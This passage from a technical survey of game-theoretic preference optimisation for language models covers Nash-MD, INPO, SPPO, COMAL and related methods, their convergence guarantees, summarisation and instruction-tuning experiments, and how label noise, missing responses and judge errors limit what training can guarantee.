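where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". The next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t)).

The mixture serves both as the opponent and as the starting point for the update.

Munos and colleagues prove that, if π\* is the penalised Nash policy, each update satisfies

KL(π\*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\*‖π_t) + 2η².

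The mixture step brings π_ref into the calculation, and the resulting terms combine into the penalised payoff of π\* against m_t. That payoff is at least one half against every policy, so the combined terms cannot increase the distance. Each update therefore removes a fraction ητ of the remaining divergence and adds an error of at most 2η². If the learning rate shrinks over time as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), starting from t = 0, the result after T updates is

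KL(π\*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This guarantee covers the newest policy, so the earlier ones don't have to be stored. It assumes a tabular policy and exact win rates. With these learning rates and π_ref as the starting policy, the first update uses π_ref as the opponent and produces the IPO solution for μ = π_ref. Later updates give the current policy more weight in the mixture. The table shows the algorithm's progress on the A/B/C preferences at τ = 0.1, with a uniform π_ref.

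| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the IPO policy) | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 2% |
| 3 | 43% | 55% | 2% |
| 5 | 37% | 60% | 3% |
| Equilibrium | 31% | 64% | 5% |

Three updates are enough to put B first. The general bound guarantees only much slower convergence. At τ = 0.1 it equals 800/(T + 1), but the divergence of π\* from π_ref can never exceed 1/(2τ) = 5, so the bound gives no information for about the first 160 updates. By Pinsker's inequality, it guarantees that every win rate is within 0.1 of the equilibrium policy's after about 40,000 updates, or about four million at τ = 0.01.

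For language models, Munos and colleagues use a simpler version, Nash-MD-PG (PG for policy gradient). It takes one gradient step at a time against a mixture of π and π_ref, with the weight of π_ref fixed at β. Setting β = 0 gives self-play, and β = 1 gives training against π_ref alone. IPO-MD, from Calandriello and colleagues, uses the IPO loss and draws both responses from the mixture, whereas Nash-MD-PG draws one from π and the other from the mixture. For β between 0 and 1, the two methods therefore have different gradients, but they have the same stationary points.

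That stationary point is the Nash policy for τ only when β = 0. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the mixture is the Nash policy for a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − β), and the trained policy is a best response to that mixture under the original penalty. At τ = 0.25 and β = 0.5, the trained policy in the A/B/C example is 44% A, 43% B and 13% C, which lies between the IPO policy (49% A, 38% B) and the Nash policy (40% A, 46% B). The guarantee for Nash-MD does not cover a fixed β, because its proof ties the weight of π_ref to a shrinking learning rate.

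Sampling from the mixture is also difficult. Choosing between π and π_ref at random would give an ordinary average, not a geometric one, and rescaling the geometric mixture would require a sum over all possible responses. Both papers therefore mix the two policies' scores one token at a time, which can give a different result from the true mixture. Suppose both policies start a reply with "Yes" or "No" equally often and agree on how to continue after "Yes". After "No", one policy chooses the first of two continuations 90% of the time and the other chooses it 10%. The true geometric mixture with equal weights starts with "Yes" 62.5% of the time, because it favours responses on which the policies agree, while the token-by-token version starts with "Yes" 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

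### Small updates by regression

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), from Zhang and colleagues, avoids sampling from the mixture by using the current policy as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

To compute this update, they draw pairs from π_t, have a judge label them, and minimise the IPO loss with the geometric mixture m_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of τ. The target gap for each pair is then η/2. (They use η for the inverse of the learning rate; here it is the learning rate.) If ητ = 1, the mixture is π_ref and the method becomes repeated IPO, which can cycle. Smaller values of ητ keep each new policy closer to the last.

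Zhang and colleagues prove average and last-iterate convergence. With the same shrinking learning rate as Nash-MD, the last policy satisfies

KL(π\*‖π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C = max(Bτ, 1).

They assume that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) stays within some distance B of zero during training. For exact tabular updates that start from π_ref, this holds with B = 1/τ. Each update multiplies the existing spread in these log-ratios by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so the spread never exceeds 1/τ. Then C = 1, and the bound is four times the one for Nash-MD. The assumption may fail for a neural network that fits each update only roughly.

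Munos and colleagues did not expect the last policy to converge under self-play (β = 0), even in a tabular version. INPO's exact update is a form of self-play, and the guarantee shows that self-play with a penalty does converge if the updates are small enough. In the 70–30 game at τ = 0.1, the calculation for policies close to uniform gives a limit of about 8.6 on the learning rate, and repeated IPO corresponds to a rate of 10, above that limit. At a rate of 5, each self-play update reduces the distance from the Nash policy by 24% and each Nash-MD update reduces it by 42%, so Nash-MD's milder opponent also speeds up convergence here.

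Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, remove π_ref from the game altogether. Their method, SPPO, starts from a fine-tuned model and repeats

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

For each prompt, the current policy writes K responses, and the judge estimates how often each one beats the others. A regression then fits log(π(y)/π_t(y)) to η × (the response's estimated win rate − 1/2). Unlike IPO, this regression sets a separate target for each response. This addresses the problem that both responses in a pair can lose probability while the gap between them grows.

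SPPO guarantees that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, if the learning rate shrinks at the same rate and the network can fit every update exactly. Wu and colleagues do not prove that the last policy converges, and without a penalty it may not converge. In the 70–30 game with η = 1, a policy close to uniform circles the Nash policy about once every 55 updates and ends each circuit more than 40% further from it.

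The theorem also covers a slightly different loss from the one Wu and colleagues use in their experiments. The exact target subtracts the logarithm of the rescaling constant, and they replace this logarithm with η/2. The replacement is accurate if every response wins half the time or if η is small. For an even mix of polite and blunt replies in the email example, the simplified targets imply probabilities that add up to 1.01 at η = 1 and to 2.35 at η = 10. A policy's probabilities must add up to one, so at large η the regression cannot meet all its targets at once.

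### Damping the cycle

The spiral arises because each update responds to the opponent's current position, but the opponent is about to move too. An *extragradient* method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and then uses those win rates to take the real step from the original position. In the 70–30 game with η = 1 and no penalty, the ordinary update increases the distance from uniform by about 0.7%, whereas the extragradient update reduces it by about 0.7%. *Extragradient Preference Optimization*, from 2025, implements this idea with a version of the online IPO loss. Nash mirror prox, which Tiapkin and colleagues proposed in the same year, also takes two steps per update.

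*Optimism* has a similar effect but needs only one new set of win rates per update. It predicts the next change in win rates by assuming that the latest change will repeat. ONPO, from the 2025 paper on optimistic mirror descent by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, works this way.

A third method is to move the reference policy. COMAL and *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, both from 2024, approximately solve a penalised game, make its solution the new π_ref, and repeat. In the 70–30 game at τ = 0.1, each exact solution reduces the distance from the unpenalised Nash policy by about 35% once the policy is close to uniform. The final policy can therefore regain the 50% guarantee without a very small τ. The drawback is that the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original model, which was one of its purposes.

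*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, from 2025, trains a policy against several opponents at once. If the payoff is the average win rate, this is equivalent to training against one opponent that chooses among them at random. The benefit then depends on which policies are in the set and how their weights change. If the set is fixed, the objective again has a fixed opponent, with the mixture as μ.

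The table summarises the guarantees, all of which assume exact updates.

| Method | Device | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Opponent mixed with π_ref | Last policy approaches the penalised Nash policy; KL at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) |
| INPO | Small updates by regression, with a penalty | Last policy approaches the penalised Nash policy; KL at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)) |
| SPPO | Small updates by regression, no fixed reference | Average policy approaches an unpenalised Nash policy; duality gap of order 1/√T |
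| ONPO | Optimism | Duality gap of order 1/T |
| Extragradient preference optimisation, Nash mirror prox | Trial step before each update | Last policy approaches the penalised Nash policy; the bound on its distance shrinks by a constant factor per update |
| COMAL, magnetic preference optimisation | Moving reference policy | Last policy approaches an unpenalised Nash policy |

A constant factor per update is much faster than 1/T once T is large, but the factor depends on the penalty and is close to one when τ is small. Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove that optimism can achieve a constant factor without a penalty. Their result requires a Nash policy that gives every response some probability, and it applies only after an initial period. No such policy exists if some responses are so bad that every Nash policy gives them zero probability, which seems likely for language models.

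### What online training needs

Offline IPO needs a fixed file of labelled pairs, while the methods above also need a way to generate responses during training and a judge to label them immediately. People could in principle be the judges, and Munos and colleagues describe a version in which human choices enter the gradient directly, but in practice developers use a learned judge. Calandriello and colleagues trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 comparisons of summaries, then used it to train a policy with 770 million parameters. For each pair of new summaries, the preference model's estimate of the probability that one is preferred replaces the single label, so the loss weights each possible outcome by its estimated probability.

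Online IPO therefore avoids a reward model but brings back a separate network that evaluates responses. It trains the policy toward the equilibrium of the preferences this network predicts, so any errors in those predictions carry over to the policy.

The methods also differ in how many judgements they need. Online IPO needs one comparison for each pair. The simplest form of SPPO compares all K responses with one another, which takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt (ten for K = 5) if the judge gives consistent answers in both orders. Methods with a trial step need win rates against two policies for each update.

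Fresh samples fix part of the coverage problem, because the judge now compares responses that the current policy writes. They do not help with good responses that the policy almost never writes. In the earlier example, a response beats every other but has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under π_ref. With exact updates at τ = 0.1, each move of the reference policy multiplies the odds of that response by about 150, so it would become common after about 14 rounds. But if the updates rely on sampled responses, it would almost certainly never appear in a pair for the judge to compare.

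## What do experiments show?

Policies trained against their own starting model usually beat it more than 90% of the time, but in two sets of experiments they lost most of their comparisons with policies trained against a moving opponent. Much of that gap may exist because most methods with a moving opponent also collect new responses during training. The judges in these experiments are models. The opponents are whatever other policies the researchers had trained, so the lowest win rates below are upper limits on the true worst-case win rates.

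### Changing only the opponent

The summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues is the most direct test because it varies the opponent. The β setting of Nash-MD-PG moves the opponent from the current policy (β = 0) to the fixed starting model (β = 1). All runs start from the same fine-tuned summariser and use the same training judge, penalty (τ = 0.008) and number of steps (10,000). In every run, the policy generates one new response for each pair, so even the fixed-opponent run does not depend on an old dataset.

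The table gives win rates according to PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model than the training judge. The last column is each policy's lowest win rate against any of the 13 other models in the experiment.

| β | Against the starting model | Against the RLHF baseline | Lowest against another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 53.0% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 42.5% |
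| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 14.8% |

The eight policies' win rates against the starting model differ by less than five points, but each policy's lowest win rate ranges from 15% to 53%. A developer who tested only against the starting model would have thought the policies nearly equal. The fixed-opponent policy loses to the RLHF baseline, and it also loses 78.9% of its comparisons with the self-play policy and 83.7% with the β = 0.125 policy.

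The fixed-opponent policy is the worst of the trained policies, even against the starting model. This differs from the A/B/C example, where the policy trained against μ was the best at beating μ and lost elsewhere. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", in which the policy overfits the training judge's comparisons with that one opponent. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. A policy that had learned to exploit the training judge should score well with it, but that judge also ranks the fixed-opponent policy last among the trained policies, and prefers the self-play policy to it 91.8% of the time.

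Training against a weak opponent may slow down before it reaches the optimum, because once nearly every summary beats the starting model, the judge's verdicts hardly separate a good summary from a better one. The KL penalty could also be responsible. According to the training judge, the fixed-opponent policy beats the starting model 93.3% of the time and the β = 0.125 policy beats it 98.6% of the time. At τ = 0.008, the fixed-opponent objective would still favour the fixed-opponent policy if the β = 0.125 policy's KL divergence from the starting model were more than 0.053/0.008 = 6.6 units larger. We cannot tell from the win rates alone which explanation is right.

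Small differences in the table mean little. Against the RLHF baseline, the win rate falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and rises again to 56.1% as β increases from 0.125 to 0.375. With 2,000 samples per comparison, sampling error is at most about 2.3 points, too small to explain these swings, so chance differences between training runs probably add several more points. The fall from β = 0.5 to β = 1 is much larger and has no reversals. All the runs also shared hyperparameters that may have suited some values of β better than others.

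The comparison with the RLHF baseline, which was trained with a reward model, also depends on the judge. Self-play beats RLHF in 74.1% of comparisons under the training judge, but in only 48.9% under PaLM 2 Large.

### Tuning each method separately

Calandriello and colleagues ran a similar summarisation experiment, but they chose settings for each method, trained each method with three random seeds, and compared every pair of seeds on 2,000 prompts. All the methods generated new responses during training. PaLM 2 was again the judge.

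Online IPO won 60.8% of the time against online DPO, 62.1% against Nash-MD-PG and 79.1% against an RL baseline. It was level with IPO-MD, winning 51.5% of the time with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds. Nash-MD-PG was about level with online DPO and SLiC, although its β = 0.125 version had beaten every rival in the earlier experiment.

Tuning can therefore move a method several places in the ranking, although Nash-MD-PG may have been tuned less than the other methods. The stated search covers penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10, but the value listed for Nash-MD-PG is 0.008, which Munos and colleagues had used. Calandriello and colleagues also selected every policy's checkpoint by its win rate against a single fixed RL model.

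They conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are "closer to a Nash optimum" than the other methods. The reported penalty makes this hard to accept. Online IPO did best at τ = 1, and at the equilibrium for τ = 1 no response can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as it was under the starting model. By the coverage bound, such a policy beats the RL baseline at most 2.7 times as often as the starting model does. For a win rate of 79%, the starting model would have to beat the RL baseline at least 29% of the time. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, the starting model beat its RLHF baseline 1% of the time. Either the code scales τ differently from the formula, for instance by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, or the final policy is far from the equilibrium for that τ. The experiment shows that online IPO produced a strong summariser, but beating five rivals doesn't show that its policy is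 closer to the equilibrium than theirs.

### Many rounds of training on general instructions

Liu and colleagues first tested COMAL, their method with a moving reference policy, on a game with three responses, a, b and c. Judges prefer b to a 90% of the time, c to b 90% of the time, and a to c 80% of the time. The only Nash policy chooses a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

All the methods started from a policy that gives the three responses 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. Repeated DPO jumped between policies that almost always give one response, and such a policy wins only about 10% or 20% of the time against the response that beats it. Repeated IPO and SPPO circled the Nash policy without approaching it. INPO converged to the equilibrium of the penalised game, and only COMAL converged to the Nash policy of the original game. The theory predicts all these results. Since the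 researchers built the preference cycle into the game, the test cannot show whether people's preferences contain one.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on 64,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. For each instruction, a model wrote five responses and a judge picked the best and the worst as a training pair. DPO and IPO made one pass over the instructions, using responses from the starting model. Repeated IPO, INPO and COMAL split the instructions into six parts, and the latest model wrote new responses before each part. The same judge then graded the final models' responses to prompts from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark.

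| Method | Llama-3: against the starting model | Llama-3: lowest against another model | Qwen2.5: against the starting model | Qwen2.5: lowest against another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, one pass | 93.0% | 20.7% | 91.4% | 21.4% |
| DPO, one pass | 92.4% | 21.4% | 90.7% | 20.5% |
| Repeated IPO | 94.2% | 39.8% | 91.7% | 43.1% |
| INPO | 92.9% | 35.8% | 90.8% | 42.1% |
| COMAL | 90.4% | 60.2% | 90.7% | 56.9% |

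With Llama-3, COMAL has the lowest win rate in the table against the starting model, yet it is the only method that beats all the others. Its win rate against the starting model is 3.7 points below that of repeated IPO, a gap that sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would not easily produce. With Qwen2.5, the win rates against the starting model are too close to rank the methods. With both models, a DPO model that beats its starting model more than nine times in ten loses about four comparisons in five to COMAL.

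Such a rival must be far from the starting model. Under the earlier bound, DPO's win rates against two opponents cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between those opponents. For Llama-3, DPO's win rate is 92.4% against the starting model and 21.4% against COMAL, so the starting model and COMAL are at least 0.71 apart, averaged over prompts.

DPO lowered Llama-3's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 66.4 to 51.0, and its score on the coding test HumanEval from 79.2 to 65.6. Damage to the model might therefore help explain why the DPO and IPO versions of Llama-3 lost to COMAL. But on Qwen2.5, DPO left the reasoning score almost unchanged and raised the coding score slightly, and the DPO model still lost to COMAL 79.5% of the time. This suggests that damage is not the main cause.

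COMAL's lead over its closest rivals is harder to interpret. With Llama-3, its first six rounds are INPO with a weak penalty on each update. It then resets the reference policy, makes the penalty fifty times stronger and trains for twelve more rounds. INPO got worse when training continued with the weak penalty, and did badly with the strong one from the start. Liu and colleagues do not report a run of INPO that switches from the weak penalty to the strong one but keeps the same reference policy, so COMAL's 64% win rate over INPO could come from that switch. In the Qwen2.5 runs, the penalty stayed the same throughout, and COMAL still beat INPO 57.9% of the time.

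In the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, for up to 42 rounds with a different judge. COMAL's best checkpoint beat INPO's best 51.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie at this sample size. But COMAL was more stable. It kept improving until the sixth pass over the instructions, while INPO declined after five passes and repeated IPO fell behind after the first, as its answers grew rapidly longer.

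### How much comes from fresh samples?

Unlike DPO and IPO in their usual form, the game-theoretic methods generate new responses, often use more verdicts from the judge, change the opponent and sometimes update the reference policy. A few comparisons hold some of these factors fixed.

Calandriello and colleagues trained online and offline versions of the same losses at a range of penalty strengths, and the online versions did significantly better. They warn that the setting strongly favours online training, because the starting model already writes good summaries. The prompts probably favour it too, because the online runs used news articles from the XSum dataset, which also supplied the test prompts, whereas the preference pairs available for offline training came from summaries of Reddit posts.

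The Llama-3 results allow a closer comparison. The reported repeated-IPO model had finished six rounds, which together make one pass over the instructions. It was therefore trained on about as many instructions as ordinary IPO, with the same number of responses per instruction and the same judge. It beat ordinary IPO 79.3% of the time. The gap must come from the newer responses, the reference policy that moves with them, or the tuning of the two methods, since more verdicts can't explain it.

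After three passes, COMAL beat ordinary IPO 78.4% of the time. Converging to an equilibrium and using three times as many judged responses therefore gave no measurable advantage against ordinary IPO. COMAL's extra strength appears only in direct comparisons with the other repeated methods.

Liu and colleagues also report results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4 acts as the judge. For Qwen2.5, the one-pass methods scored 53.2 and 54.3, repeated IPO scored 64.5 and COMAL scored 63.0. Repeated sampling therefore still improved scores under the new judge, but COMAL no longer led repeated IPO. The opponent also changed, so either change could explain why COMAL lost its lead.

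In IPO, the effects of new responses and a moving opponent are hard to separate because the policy that writes the pairs is also the opponent. The β comparison by Munos and colleagues separates them, since the policy writes new responses even at β = 1, where the opponent is fixed. That run still lost to nearly every other policy. Together, the two experiments suggest that new responses help most when the opponent also improves. This benefit could arise without cyclic preferences, because a stronger opponent also gives the judge harder and more informative comparisons.

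### A comparison on image models

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, applied a version of INPO, called Diff.-NPO, to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For each prompt, the current model generated eight images, five automatic scorers ranked them, and the best and worst formed a training pair. The DPO baseline used the same online procedure. Diff.-NPO's win rate against the original model, averaged over the five scorers, was higher than online DPO's in all six tests, by between 1.5 and 5 percentage points. The largest difference was for SDXL, the larger of the two models, on the PartiPrompts set, where Diff.-NPO's win rate was 77.0% and online DPO's was 72.0%.

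Online DPO and Diff.-NPO both sample online, so comparing them seems to test the game-theoretic part alone. They differ in the policy that the update must stay close to. Online DPO uses the reference policy π_ref, while Diff.-NPO uses a mixture that gives weight γ to π_ref and 1 − γ to the previous policy, so γ = 1 is online DPO. Among the positive values tested, γ = ½ gave the best scores on three of the five scorers.

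However, changing γ also changes the strength of the penalty. At the start of each update, the new policy equals the previous one, so the term for the previous policy is zero. The gradient then has the same direction as in online DPO with the penalty strength multiplied by γ. Setting γ = ½ therefore leads to the same stationary points as halving the penalty in online DPO, but with smaller steps. If the penalty setting stayed the same across these runs, the improvement may come from a weaker pull towards π_ref. Online DPO with half the penalty would be the natural control.

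Hu and colleagues also compare the trained models only with the original model, not with one another, and they grade the results with the same scorers that picked the training pairs. In the Llama-3 experiment, this kind of evaluation ranked COMAL last, so the image results don't show how Diff.-NPO would do directly against online DPO.

Hu and colleagues also found that the squared loss of IPO and INPO did worse than a logistic loss. The win rate on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, was 54.8% with the squared loss and 60.3% with the logistic loss. Their explanation is that IPO can recover average scores only if the labels of a close pair sometimes disagree, which never happens if the judge always marks the higher-ranked response as the winner. This also applies to the language experiments. Liu and colleagues also trained on the best and worst of several responses. Their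 results therefore compare practical recipes that depart from the theorems about IPO and INPO.

### Do the preferences form cycles?

If preferences were strongly cyclic, comparisons between trained policies might be cyclic too. PaLM 2's comparisons of the 14 models of Munos and colleagues do contain cycles. In one, the RLHF baseline beats self-play with a win rate of 51.1%, self-play beats one of the averaged policies with 51.2%, and that policy beats the RLHF baseline with 51.0%. All three win rates are within sampling error of a tie, and every other cycle in the table also includes contests this close. One policy, trained with β = 0.125, beats all 13 others.

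The comparisons reported by Calandriello and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues contain no cycles between policies. In each experiment, one model beat every rival it met. The failures of fixed-opponent training in these experiments therefore do not depend on such cycles.

The win rates still do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For Llama-3, DPO beats the starting model 92.4% of the time and COMAL beats DPO 78.6% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, COMAL should then beat the starting model 97.8% of the time, but it does so only 90.4% of the time. Averaging over prompts can cause such a mismatch even if Bradley–Terry holds for every prompt, so the mismatch doesn't show that the judge violates Bradley–Terry on any individual prompt.

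The judge in that experiment does violate Bradley–Terry, but it cannot produce cycles between responses. Liu and colleagues built it to imitate a diverse population by averaging the preference probabilities of two Bradley–Terry reward models. Suppose response y scores d₁ higher than y' under the first reward model and d₂ higher under the second. Then

P(y ≻ y') = ½σ(d₁) + ½σ(d₂).

This exceeds one half exactly when σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), that is, when d₁ + d₂ > 0. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher summed reward. On every prompt, the response with the highest sum beats or ties all the others. The unpenalised Nash policy can always give this response, and a policy that maximised the summed reward would give it too. The judge can still violate strong stochastic transitivity, so IPO may rank the wrong response first, as in the A/B/C example. But the judge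 has no cyclic preferences between responses, so handling such cycles cannot explain COMAL's success with this judge.

Liu and colleagues cite 1954 and 1969 studies of human decisions as evidence that people have cyclic preferences. How often people's preferences between pieces of text form cycles is a separate question, and measuring it takes some care because noise alone can produce many cycles even when the underlying preferences are consistent. A judge who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs among three responses would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. Suppose instead that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 65%. One label per pair then gives a cycle 23% of the time, although the majority ranks the responses A, B, C. A useful measurement needs enough repeated judgements to establish the majority preference for each pair.

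### Benchmark scores and missing opponents

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks for chat models, measure how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of one fixed opponent. COMAL scored below repeated IPO on Arena-Hard with both models, and Liu and colleagues note that comparison with a single GPT-4 baseline does not match COMAL's objective. Two models with equal scores on such a benchmark may be far from equal when compared directly.

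A strong fixed opponent is more useful than a weak one for comparing policies. For Llama-3, repeated IPO and one-pass DPO differ by less than two points against the starting model. On Arena-Hard, where the opponent is GPT-4, repeated IPO scores 43.8 and one-pass DPO scores 33.0. The trained models beat the starting model nearly every time, which leaves little room for a difference to show, but GPT-4's answers are much harder to beat.

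None of these experiments trains an opponent specifically to beat a finished DPO or IPO policy, so they do not measure any such policy's worst-case win rate. The Llama-3 results show that DPO's worst-case win rate is at most 21%, and a dedicated opponent might lower that bound. In their β = 1 run, Munos and colleagues train a policy to beat the frozen starting model, and the same procedure could be applied to a finished DPO policy. The result would still be only an upper limit, because the trained opponent may not be the strongest possible one. Their dedicated opponent beat the starting model 94.3% of the time, but the RLHF baseline, which had a different objective, beat it 99.0% of the time.

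Another test would take less compute because it needs no training. It would compare the best of five responses from a policy with a single new response from the same policy. The method of Liu and colleagues already has the policy write five responses and the judge rank them. With a perfectly consistent judge, the best of five would win 83% of the time, by the earlier n/(n + 1) formula. With Llama-3, COMAL's final policy wins at least 60% of its comparisons with each of the other methods, but it might still lose heavily to its own best-of-five samples. An exact unpenalised Nash policy would tie with its own best-of-five samples, so the test would also help show how far a trained policy is from the equilibrium.

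## What if the preference data or the judge is wrong?

The guarantees so far assume that training uses people's true preferences, but in practice it uses a limited set of labels or a learned judge. The labels contain nothing about responses that μ never produced, so no method that learns from them alone can guarantee a win rate against opponents that use those responses. A learned judge can compare any two responses, but a Nash policy is unbeatable only according to that judge. If the judge errs by at most ε on every pair, the policy still wins at least ½ − ε of its comparisons. A small average error guarantees much less, because training moves the policy towards responses that the judge overrates.

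### Random mistakes in the labels

Random label errors do the least harm. If each label is wrong with probability f, whatever the pair, the preference measured from the labels is (1 − f) · P + f · (1 − P), which is 1 − 2f times as far from one half as the true P. All average scores shrink towards one half by the same factor, so IPO ranks responses as before and learns the same policy as it would from clean labels with τ multiplied by 1/(1 − 2f). At f = 25%, τ is effectively doubled. The unpenalised Nash policy does not change.

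That argument needs unlimited data, but Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC with limited data and a limited number of training steps. They assume that the network's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each of two possible answers. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly even when the flip rate is close to one half. The flip rate must stay below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels. The new pairs must come from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the result does not cover responses missing from the data, nor does it cover mistakes that always favour the same kind of response, such as a preference for longer answers.

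### Responses that never appear in the data

Suppose μ gives only replies A and B, and judges always prefer A. The labels would be the same whether a third reply, C, would always beat both or always lose to both.

Suppose a policy gives A with probability a and C with probability c. If C is the best reply, the policy wins only c/2 of the time against an opponent that always gives C. If C is the worst reply, the policy wins only a/2 of the time against an opponent that always gives A. Since a + c cannot exceed one, at least one of these win rates is 25% or less. No training method can therefore guarantee a win rate above 25% against all opponents, and more labels comparing A with B would not help.

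A more modest aim is to do as well as any policy that the data cover, which here means always giving A. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that a small change to DPO achieves a version of this aim under Bradley–Terry. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in DPO's loss with

π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The extra term adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π. This average is the coverage measure C̄ from the earlier bounds, with π_ref as the data policy. The theorem has three main conditions:

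- π_ref writes both responses in each pair, and the labels follow Bradley–Terry with rewards between 0 and R.
- The class of policies contains the exact optimum of the penalised objective.
- For every policy in the class, the implied rewards of any two responses differ by at most V.

Then, with high probability, the average reward of any comparison policy exceeds that of the trained policy by at most a constant times

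V · e^(2R) · √(C̄ · log(number of policies in the class) / n),

where n is the number of labelled pairs and C̄ is the coverage of the comparison policy. This bound requires a penalty strength suited to that C̄. DPO's error can instead depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The guarantee concerns average reward, and as the earlier examples showed, a policy can match a rival's average reward and still lose most comparisons with it.

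The chi-squared divergence works because it limits a reward model's error on the policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from π is at most √C̄ times the root-mean-square error on responses from π_ref. KL divergence gives no comparable limit. A policy that half the time gives a response that π_ref gives once in a million, and otherwise behaves like π_ref, has a KL divergence of only 6.2 but a C̄ of about 250,000. With rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, χPO's optimal policy can make a response at most 1 + 1/τ, or 11, times as likely as it is under π_ref, compared with about 22,000 times under a KL penalty.

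Huang and colleagues give an example with n preference pairs, in which π_ref gives a safe reply half the time, each of two rare replies with probability 1/(2n), and a bad reply otherwise. The safe reply has a reward of ½ and the bad one 0. One rare reply has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which. With n = 1,000, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare reply, so the fit may pick the wrong one. If it does, then at a penalty strength of τ = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare reply 96% of the time, while χPO gives the safe reply 99.5% of the time. A stronger penalty largely fixes this, and at τ = 0.15 DPO gives the safe reply 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to argue that DPO can fail at every penalty strength.

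GPT-4o also compared summaries from one-billion-parameter models trained with χPO and DPO against a fixed baseline. At τ = 0.05, after one pass over the data, χPO won 56.5% of the time and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.005, DPO fell to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. χPO tolerated weak penalties and long training much better, but the best result for each method was about the same.

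### General preferences need more coverage

Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, covering the best policy is not enough. Suppose that μ gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and that the judges come from one of the two populations below.

| | A beats B | C beats A | C beats B | Policies that no opponent beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 50% | 100% | 25% | Give B at least two thirds of the time, never C |
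| Population 2 | 50% | 25% | 100% | Give A at least two thirds of the time, never C |

Both populations produce the same labels, because the data compare only A with B. Each population has a Nash policy that uses only A and B, but no single policy is unbeatable in both. An even mixture of A and B loses 62.5% of its comparisons with C in either population. A method can guarantee a win rate of at most 41.7%, which it achieves by giving each of the three replies a third of the time.

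This could not happen under Bradley–Terry, because if A and B tie, they have equal rewards and do equally well against C and every other reply. With general preferences, two replies that look equal in the data can do very differently against a reply outside it.

Huang and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem of this kind. They construct two preference functions and a data policy such that, for each function, some Nash policy gives every response at most twice as often as the data policy does. Even if the correct function is known to be one of these two, any method has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 for one of them, however many labels it has. They measure payoffs as 2P − 1, so their gap is four times the exploitability, and the expected worst-case win rate for that function is at most 46.9%.

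They then ask what data would be enough. Their iterative version of χPO fits a preference model to the labels and uses it to train a policy against itself with the chi-squared penalty. The average of the resulting policies has low exploitability if some opponent that π_ref covers well does almost as well against that average as the best response does. This condition fails in the two-population example because the strongest opponent may be C. An older condition, *unilateral coverage*, requires enough data to compare the Nash policy with every possible response, including bad ones. Preference datasets for language models fall far short of this because they contain only a tiny fraction of the texts a model could write.

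### What an error in the judge costs

A learned judge fills these gaps with predictions. Let P̂ be its preference function and suppose that P̂(y ≻ y') is within ε of P(y ≻ y') for every pair. If π̂ is an unpenalised Nash policy for P̂, then P̂(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ ½ for every opponent π'. A win rate is an average over pairs, so replacing P̂ with P changes it by at most ε. Therefore

P(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ ½ − ε.

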